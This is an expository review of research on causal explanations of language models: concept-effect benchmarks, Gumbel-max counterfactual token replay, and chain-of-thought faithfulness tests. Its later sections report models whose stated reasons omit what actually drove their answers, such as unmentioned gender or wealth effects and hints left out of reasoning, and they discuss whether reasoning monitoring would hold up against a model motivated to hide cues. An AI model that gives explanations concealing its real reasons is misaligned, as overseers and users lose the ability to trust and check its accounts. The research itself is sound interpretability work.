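Counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal on LIBERTy to how each dataset defines the right answer. People wrote the counterfactual reviews by making small edits to existing texts, and a language model asked for a counterfactual does much the same, so a good score on the reviews shows that the model edits as people do. In LIBERTy, the right answer comes from the equations, and a language model that has not seen them can only guess how the other attributes should change.

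Gemini-1.5-Pro, the Google model that wrote the counterfactuals for the test, received the names of the mediators but not the equations. The equation for work experience is especially hard to guess. It gives an applicant more years of work if she has more education, although at a given age a person who has studied longer has had less time to work. Toker and colleagues argue that their equations needn't match reality, because the aim is to explain the model, not the world. But the equations determine which counterfactual counts as correct, so a rewriter that sensibly gave a more educated applicant fewer years of work would score lower.

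However, the results for the individual datasets don't fit this explanation well. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom. Changing one of these five should leave everything else on the list unchanged, so the equations require only a small local edit. Written counterfactuals should therefore do best on this dataset if the main problem is guessing how a change spreads, but they did worst on it, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

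One of the matching methods searches for texts in which all the other concepts have the same values as in the original, so it holds the mediators fixed and leaves out the indirect part of the effect. It still clearly beat the written counterfactuals, with an error distance of 0.45.

The source of the texts may matter more. Matching compares one GPT-4o text with others that GPT-4o wrote in the same way, whereas the written counterfactuals are GPT-4o texts edited by Gemini. A model trained on unedited GPT-4o texts may react to the change of style. Averaging over three matches may also help, since Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several counterfactuals improved every method they tested, including rewriting. Averaging would matter most for order-faithfulness. The written counterfactuals scored only 0.10 on this measure when used to explain Llama-3.1 on the disease data, far below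 the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because many edits left the prediction unchanged. Two estimated effects of zero are tied, so they can't match the true order.

Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts for writing counterfactuals, using CVs and the three trained models. They chose the prompt that listed both confounders and mediators and called it the best, but another prompt scored better in their own results, with an error distance of 0.54 rather than 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 rather than 0.54. They describe this other prompt as telling Gemini to fix all the other concepts, but the printed version says that some may need adjusting. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether causal instructions help.

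LIBERTy shows that good results on human-edited reviews don't guarantee good results elsewhere, but it doesn't establish why. One informative test would be to have GPT-4o rewrite its own texts and to average over three rewrites.

### Which concepts the models respond to

The same counterfactuals show how strongly each model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and average it over the cases. They also calculate how much the concept changes the true label in the equations. These are some of the results for workplace violence:

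| | Race | Gender | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (trained on the data) | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 |
| Llama-3.1 (instructions only) | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o (instructions only) | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 |
| True effect in the equations | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to changes in concepts, especially race, gender and age. They attribute this to *post-training*, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. GPT-4o's scores in the CV data were below the true effects for all three concepts, at 0.417 against 0.636 for race, 0.208 against 0.369 for gender and 0.355 against 0.913 for age.

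GPT-4o's score for race in the violence data is 0.724, which is above the true effect and the highest of the five models. Much of this apparent response to race may come from the nurse's department. In the equations, race affects which department a nurse works in, so the counterfactual text reports the new department along with the new race, and GPT-4o responded very strongly to the department, with a score of 1.203. The same could be true of gender, which also affects the department. To find out, one would have to measure the direct effect of race by changing the nurse's race and keeping the department fixed.

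The evidence that the models are especially insensitive to demographic concepts is weak. In the violence data, Llama-3.1 had almost the same score, between 0.208 and 0.227, for all seven concepts, including non-demographic ones such as seniority and type of licence. In the CV data, GPT-4o responded less to certificates (0.227) than to race or age. We also shouldn't expect either model to match the true effects, because neither had seen the data that the equations produced.

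GPT-4o's results need extra caution because it also wrote the texts. It may recognize its own ways of expressing an attribute more readily than other models do, or it may have understated an attribute when writing. Since the scores add up absolute changes, any reaction to incidental wording raises them. Comparing two versions of a text with identical attributes but different wording would show how large the score is when no concept has changed.

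### Comparing concept effects with the reasons a model gives

Researchers can use concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question about two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

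To measure such mismatches, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is the causal effect, the average over the rewritten questions x′ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ P(y | x′) · ln [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. For the nursing question, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is the share of the model's explanations, for the original and rewritten questions, that present the concept as a reason. For gender, this share is 0. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in exact proportion to their effects, and negative if they mostly mention those with the smallest effects.

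GPT-4o listed the concepts, rewrote the questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with 50 answers to every version of each question. They used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. With so few questions, they estimated the effects and correlations jointly with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. These are the average faithfulness scores, with 90% intervals:

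| | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least advanced of the three models, has the highest score on both tests, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be different. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined.

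| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / mentions | GPT-4o: effect / mentions | Claude: effect / mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never their wealth, which had a large effect. When the researchers removed the information about their wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. So the models' refusal to choose depended partly on the mention of a social group, although their explanations attributed it only to the question's ambiguity. Matton and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training that discourages potentially harmful answers. They found the pattern in many questions,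 and more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 more often showed a social bias without mentioning it. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, the model became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. This bias runs against the usual stereotype, so a test for stereotyped answers alone would have missed it. A single score is also a poor guide to which model is safer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34, but an unexplained preference between two people may do more harm than an unexplained refusal to choose.

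Claude's score of 0.45 on the same question means very little. All three effects were 0.03, so its answer hardly depended on anything the researchers changed. A correlation ignores the size of the effects and compares only their relative differences, which are too small to matter here. The interval is therefore wide, from −0.18 to 1.00.

In one medical question, Claude had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed during cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who used the explanation to check the answer would have examined evidence that affected it less than her mental state did.

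Unlike Toker and colleagues, Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change while all the others stay fixed, so they measure direct effects. This suits their purpose, because an explanation that cites a patient's mental state should be about that information, not everything it might have caused. But they acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If GPT-4o removes an applicant's gender but leaves a typically female first name, the model being tested may give the same answer, and the measured effect of gender will be close to zero. An explanation that correctly cited gender would then count as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together to catch such cases.

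## Replaying a generated text with the same random draws

Toker and colleagues generated their CVs at temperature zero, but language models usually sample their words, so two runs on the same prompt tend to produce different texts. If a researcher changes one word of the prompt and runs the model again, the difference between the two texts reflects both the change and the random sampling. Averaging over many runs removes the randomness but doesn't show what one particular text would have been with the changed prompt.

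In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, "the color of the sea", and ask how the answer would have continued if the model had chosen purple. A fresh run from "purple" might continue "Thanks for asking", but so might a fresh run from "blue", so that continuation can't be attributed to the change of colour. Reusing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed fixes a sequence of random numbers and the words up to "purple" are already part of the input in the second run. The first number is then used for the word after "purple" instead of the first word of the answer. To repeat the draws, one has to know which draw belongs to which token and which token it would select under different probabilities.

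### The Gumbel-max trick

The *Gumbel-max trick* is a way of sampling that separates the model's calculation from the chance. For each token i in the vocabulary, the program adds a random number gᵢ to the logit zᵢ and chooses the token with the largest sum:

token = argmax (zᵢ + gᵢ), where gᵢ = −ln(−ln Vᵢ)

Each Vᵢ is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the formula gives gᵢ a *Gumbel distribution*. Suppose there are three tokens, and the experimenter lowers the second one's logit from 1.0 to 0.2 but keeps the noise:

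| Token | Noise | Original logit | Original sum | New logit | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | **2.1** |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.0 | **2.5** | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The original run selects the second token and the replay selects the first. Since the noise is the same, the lower logit must have caused the switch. With this noise, the second token would still have been selected at any logit above 0.6.

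The trick doesn't alter the model's probabilities. The probability density that token i wins with a sum of x is

e^(zᵢ − x) · exp(−Z·e^(−x)), where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Integrating over all x gives exp(zᵢ) / Z, which is the softmax formula. The density is the product of this probability and a factor that doesn't depend on i. So the size of the winning sum is independent of which token won, and it follows a Gumbel distribution with location parameter ln Z.

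### Recovering the noise from a finished text

Often the text already exists and nobody saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that would have produced it, a procedure they call *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. It requires the logits at every step, and it works like this for each token of the text:

1. Draw the winning sum from the Gumbel distribution centred on ln Z.
2. Draw the sums of all the other tokens from their own Gumbel distributions, cut off at the winning sum so that none of them can exceed it.
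3. Subtract each token's logit from its sum to get its noise.

In the three-token example, ln Z is 2.41. Suppose the first step gives a winning sum of 2.5 for the second token. *TACC* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for categorical outcomes, uses the formula z − ln(e^(z − b) − ln V) to turn a random number V into a sum below a ceiling b for a token with logit z. With b = 2.5 and V = 0.5 for both of the other tokens, the first token's sum is 1.74 and the third's is 0.25, so the inferred noise for the three tokens, in order, is −0.26, 1.5 and 0.25. If the second token's logit then falls to 0.2, the first token wins by 1.74 to 1.70. But if V had been 0.4 for the first token, its sum would have been only 1.58, and the second token would still have won.

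Inferring the noise therefore gives a distribution of counterfactuals instead of a single one. Across all the noise consistent with the original choice, the second token stays 52% of the time, the first replaces it 42% of the time, and the third replaces it 6% of the time. With the same lower logit but new random draws, the second token would appear only 13% of the time.

If the experimenter changes nothing, replay returns the observed outcome with probability 1, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points out for the same construction in sequential decision problems. Any difference in a replayed text therefore comes from the experimenter's change.

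The procedure also works on text that no model wrote. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) treats a student's essay as if a language model had produced it, recovers noise consistent with the essay, and reuses that noise with a prompt that asks for a different score on one marking criterion. The method multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor β, and a higher β keeps the revision closer to the student's wording. Multiplying the noise affects the choice of each token in the same way as changing the temperature, so unless β is 1, the revision is useful but not strictly a counterfactual.

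On school students' summaries, the revisions had a similarity of 0.391 to the originals, where 1 means identical, and an agreement of 0.668 with the intended scores. A method that finds and replaces influential words kept more of the original (0.498), but its agreement with the intended scores was only 0.103. McNichols and colleagues also trained their model further on scored essays, so these figures don't measure the effect of replay alone.

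### Changing a word that the model wrote

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the noise from it, so they don't need to infer anything. They tested this on two open models of about the same size, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure, sees it vanish and ends in regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random draws. With the original draws, the second sentence was identical, but the story later diverged and ended with Maeve kissing her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the captain's fate in the last few words, from "haunted by the what-ifs" to "lost at sea".

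Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes, but the new ending is weak evidence of how sensitive they are. If two tokens have almost equal sums of logit and random draw, a tiny shift in the logits can reverse their order, and every later word then depends on the new token.

For a larger test, they generated answers to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They made two altered versions of each answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half, for 4,000 in total. They measured *edit distance*, the number of single insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled by length. For both models, replayed continuations were closer to the originals than freshly sampled ones. This also held when they restricted sampling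 to the most likely tokens, as is common.

They then used replay to look for bias. They asked each model for census records of fictional people and got 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They changed each person's sex or race and replayed the rest of the record. In Llama's records, men and women had exactly the same median income, yet most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. In Ministral's records, Asian Americans' education levels fell when their race changed, and those who became Black shifted from scientific and technical occupations towards the humanities.

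In these records, an attribute can affect only what is written after it. The models wrote sex before race and occupation, and income before education. The total effect of sex on income can therefore include the effect of a change in the person's race, but not of a change in education. In LIBERTy, the researchers' equations determine which attributes can affect which. Chatzi and colleagues also measured the direct effect of sex on income, holding fixed everything else written before income. The direct effect was in the same direction as the total effect and varied less between people.

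### Side effects of editing a model

Replay can also show what happens to a text when the model itself changes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three kinds of change on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, and Llama 3 8B:

- **Knowledge editing:** a method called MEMIT altered GPT2-XL's weights to move the Louvre to Rome or the habitat of koalas to New Zealand.
- **Steering:** adjustments to the activations during generation made a model more truthful, or made its biographies of men resemble those of women.
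- **Instruction tuning:** further training taught Llama to follow instructions.

They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it through the changed model. Few of these sentences concern the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should change almost none of the continuations.

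MEMIT changed the text least, with an edit distance of 10–15%. In the random samples that Ravfogel and colleagues published, each MEMIT edit left four of five sentences untouched, while steering and instruction tuning changed all five. In the one sentence that the koala edit changed, a species "native to" Mexico became native to Switzerland, so the edit apparently affected statements about where other animals live.

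Edit distance probably exaggerates the side effects. In one sentence, the original Llama described a weightlifter "born 18 June 1987 in Giza, Egypt", and the tuned model left out the birthplace and called him a squash player. Replay assigns the noise by position in the text, so once a phrase drops out, each later word is sampled with noise drawn for a different word. Replay then preserves little more than a fresh run would. Comparing the two models' token probabilities on the same text would avoid this problem.

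Ravfogel and colleagues also collected 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the replayed sentences placed it in Rome and the others still mentioned Paris. The recovered noise favours the word that the original contained, so the share that still mentioned Paris doesn't measure how often the edited model would write "Paris" in fresh text. Three of the thirteen prompts already included "Paris", which may have kept some sentences from changing.

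The replayed sentences changed in other ways too. In one original, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, while in its counterpart Pope Hadrian did so in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as either side effects or spurious associations in the model. But a pope is a more plausible founder for a museum in Rome, so some of these changes may be reasonable consequences of the new location.

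### Other noise models give other counterfactuals

The Gumbel-max trick is only one of many ways to sample from given probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, which introduced the method for medical treatment decisions, show how much the choice can matter. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes:

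| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A standard way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and choose the one where a random number lands. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the intervention, outcome 1 has no length and outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25, so the same number lands on whichever outcome comes next. That is outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders give the correct probabilities before and after the intervention, so we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data. Under the Gumbel-max trick, outcome 2 stays 77% of the time and outcome 4 replaces it 23% of the time.

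Oberst and Sontag defend the Gumbel-max version because it satisfies *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome can switch from i to j only if the intervention multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. A switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 breaks this rule, because outcome 2's probability didn't change and outcome 3's fell.

Mechanisms other than Gumbel noise also satisfy stability, so Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which a person adds random noise to a fixed score for each option and picks the highest total. If a language model chooses this way among more than two tokens, with independent noise from the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. This proof of uniqueness depends on accepting Thurstone's model, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their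 reliance on it as an appeal to precedent.

Chatzi and colleagues also tried the number-line sampler on Llama. Its replayed texts were closer to the originals than newly sampled texts were, but not as close as those replayed with the Gumbel-max trick. This confirms that Gumbel noise preserves more of the text, but it doesn't show that Gumbel noise gives the right counterfactual.

Over all the texts that a model might write, the replayed versions have the same overall distribution as fresh texts from the changed model, so the expected average change in income among the fictional people is the same for every valid sampler. But the share of people whose income stays exactly the same can differ between samplers, and so can any statement about one person. Researchers who report results that depend on the sampler should repeat them with another one.

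### When the same word means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to replaying tokens at all. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then consider what the model would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Replay makes "2" more likely because the model chose "2" before, so hiding from the bear counts as evidence that the model would have faced the lion.

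The same thing happens in ordinary prose. One test biography described a New Jersey native who "went on to" write stories for a newspaper. After gender steering, the replayed text kept "went" but continued with "to Boston College" and a law degree, making the person a lawyer instead of a journalist.

Pona and colleagues instead hold fixed the meaning of what the model wrote. They label each possible action with a category, such as cautious or reckless, and proceed in three steps:

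1. From the observed category, infer the noise behind the choice of category.
2. Use this noise to calculate how likely each category is in the new situation.
3. Divide each category's probability among its actions in proportion to the model's own probabilities for them.

Suppose the model, facing the lion, chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is reckless. If the earlier caution raises the probability of a cautious choice from 0.5 to 0.8, the three probabilities become 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32. The method needs only samples from the model, though many of them, and doesn't need its logits.

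They compared this with token replay in two experiments. The first steered GPT2-XL's biographies from male to female, using 250 biographies. The second replaced the last token of a Reddit comment and had the model continue it. The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable category after the change differed from the original one:

| Experiment | Category | Abstract method | Token replay |
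|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Topics found by GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Topics found by GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Topics found by GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 67% |

The steering still worked, since the two methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns. The abstract method's repeated counterfactuals of the same text were also closer to each other in meaning in 72–82% of comparisons.

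The table mostly confirms that the method works as designed. It uses the observed category to generate the new text, so the category should usually stay the same. The labels are also imperfect. The emotion classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the profession classifier. The first step also still needs a noise model for categories, so Pona and colleagues still face the problem that several noise models fit the same probabilities.

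The better method depends on the question. To predict what a cautious agent would do about the lion, it makes sense to carry over its caution and ignore the option's number. But if someone steers a model's biographies from male to female and wants to know whether the professions also change, a method that tends to preserve the profession will hide much of that change in individual texts. Token replay is more suitable for that question, and fresh samples from the original and steered models can be used to check whether the professions shift overall.

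## Editing the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, becomes part of the context, so the answer can depend on it. But the model might have given the same answer without it. Even if the answer follows from the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out something in the prompt that influenced the answer.

Early studies of both problems appeared in 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added cues to prompts that pushed models such as GPT-3.5 towards particular answers, and found that the models justified those answers without mentioning the cues. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changed.

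### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, they had a language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

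The table shows some of their results. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
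| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but less than 10% on each of the three sets of school science questions. On LogiQA it changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so reasoning can have a large effect without being useful.

In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the second figure was changed to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation.

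Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helps in less obvious ways. Replacing it with a row of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation from a longer text doesn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

Easy questions raise the same problem as a prompt that states the same fact twice, because the model may be able to get the answer from either its written reasoning or the question alone. This may also explain why larger models appeared less faithful on most of the tasks, since a more capable model depends less on writing out the steps.

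### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Reasoning models* are language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through long chains of thought. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a test like Turpin's on three of them. They asked exam questions with and without a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and kept the cases where the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Another model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the cue.

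| Cue | Qwen reasoning model (%) | Gemini reasoning model (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Best ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the right answer in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models acknowledged most cues far more often than the ordinary models did, but still usually left them out. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost none of the models acknowledged that the question had changed their answer.

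Some of these omissions may be accurate. The cues switched around 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers, but 1–5% of answers also switched for unrelated reasons. If a cue is weak, a noticeable share of the switches to its answer could have happened without it, and in those cases reasoning that omits the cue is accurate.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the gap between the two kinds of model. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, whereas DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on the final answer. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it preferred those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers used.

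Reasoning can be influenced by a cue it doesn't mention. In one example, the professor favoured the Hohokam as the answer to a question about a culture known as the temple-mound builders. A model falsely wrote that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders, and chose them. The cue probably led to the false statement, which then led to the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this with *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the rest. A significant part passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The study also sampled several chains of thought per question. The chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply with more samples for a professor's hint, but barely rose for black squares. A single sample can therefore make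 a model seem less open about some hints than it is.

How often a model acknowledges hints can also differ between its reasoning and the answer that follows. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Both results come from keyword counts, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

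*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid the cue behind a calculation or puzzle that a model had to solve before it could use the cue. The eleven models tended to write out this work even when they could have done it silently. Nobody had told them to conceal anything, so the result may not hold for a model with a reason to hide its use of the cue.

### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

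The hint studies change the prompt and observe the reasoning. To measure what the reasoning itself does, researchers have to change it directly. The main designs differ in what they hold fixed:

| Edit | What stays fixed | What the model produces anew |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | The prompt and every other word, including later ones | The probabilities of the next token |
| Cut the text short | The prompt and everything before the cut | The answer |
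| Insert a thought | The prompt | The rest of the reasoning and the answer |
| Resample from one sentence | The prompt and all earlier sentences | That sentence, the later ones and the answer |

Suppose the reasoning contains "23 + 45 = 68" and then "68 × 2 = 136". Deleting the first calculation but keeping the second measures the first calculation's direct effect on the answer, which is small because 68 still appears in the second. Deleting the first calculation and having the model rewrite everything after it measures the total effect. The model may then get a different number, or it may do the sum again. Cutting off the reasoning after the first calculation shows whether the model can already give the answer at that point.

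### Deleting a word and asking the model about it

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied leave-one-out to single words. They used four open models: Qwen-3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights, and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. The questions were school maths problems (GSM8K), factual questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and exam questions (MMLU).

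For each word that a model wrote, they deleted one earlier word of the reasoning at a time. They compared the next-token probabilities before the deletion, P, with those after it, Q, by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ Σ P · ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · ln(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Each half is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), if they share no possible token. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays the same if P and Q are swapped. Jiang and colleagues plotted the result against the distance between the deleted word and the predicted one. Isolated words, some of them far back, had much more effect than their neighbours, so the effect did not fade smoothly with distance.

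They call a deleted word a *pivot word* if its removal changes the most probable next token and the token the model actually wrote was the most probable one either before or after the deletion. They then showed the same model the problem and its reasoning with the pivot word marked, told it which word came next, and asked whether deleting the marked word would change the next word. The Qwen models answered "no" for 31.3–79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7–46.4%. The larger model in each family did no better overall.

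A second version of the test deleted words from the prompt and measured the change in the average log-probability of the whole response. When deleting a word had a substantial effect, the models denied that the response depended on that word in 9.1–68.0% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models largely can't identify the words that steer their reasoning. The paper's main example shows that a word can be a pivot word because the next choice was nearly a tie, even if the word had little influence. Qwen-3.5-4B gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. Deleting an "and" from 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, so the most probable word changed. But a fall of 2.4 percentage points would have been enough to change it, and other tokens accounted for more than 70% of the probability both before and after the deletion.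 Treating those other tokens as a single outcome gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only about 0.004 between the two distributions, though the full value is higher if probability also shifted among them.

Some flips may also occur because deleting a word leaves a gap and shifts the positions of other words, rather than because the word is lost. Jiang and colleagues checked a version that keeps positions unchanged, but only for prompt words, where it selected the same word for suppression on over 90% of questions.

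The denial rates are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Deleting a word usually doesn't change the model's next word, so "no" is a sensible default answer. A model that always answered "no" would deny every pivot word, and one that always answered "yes" would deny none. The difference between Qwen and Gemma could therefore come from a tendency to give one answer, even if neither model's answers carry any information about its own predictions. Asking the same question about words whose deletion has no effect would reveal such a tendency.

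Three of the researchers examined 150 pivot words whose effect Qwen-3.5-4B had denied, and judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step. This confirms that the words carry little meaning, but the model had been asked what deleting them would do. GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model, which can't observe another model's activations, also mostly agreed with each model's verdicts on itself (0.55–0.66 agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The verdicts therefore probably reflect any competent reader's sense of which words matter in a text. The results show that the models are poor at predicting the effects of small edits, not that they conceal their reasons.

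### What suppressing a word achieves

Jiang and colleagues also used the verdicts to improve answers. They ranked the words of the prompt by their effect on the response and, starting with the most influential, asked the model about each word until it labeled one as filler. They then suppressed that word without shifting the positions of the others, by zeroing the numbers that the model stores for it and uses through attention when generating later text. The model then answered again.

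Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, the largest gain of 8.9 points. The average gains over five sets of questions were 3.9 points for this model and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the other three. The choice of word mattered a great deal for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K:

| Prompt word suppressed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| The most influential word, whatever the model's verdict | 44.2 |
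| The most influential word that the model called filler | 81.2 |
| A random other word that it called filler | 75.6 |
| The least influential word that it called filler | 74.5 |
| The most influential word that GPT-5.6 called filler | 82.7 |

The most influential word is often a number that the calculation needs, which explains the fall to 44.2%. Another model's verdicts worked slightly better (last row), so the improvement doesn't require self-knowledge.

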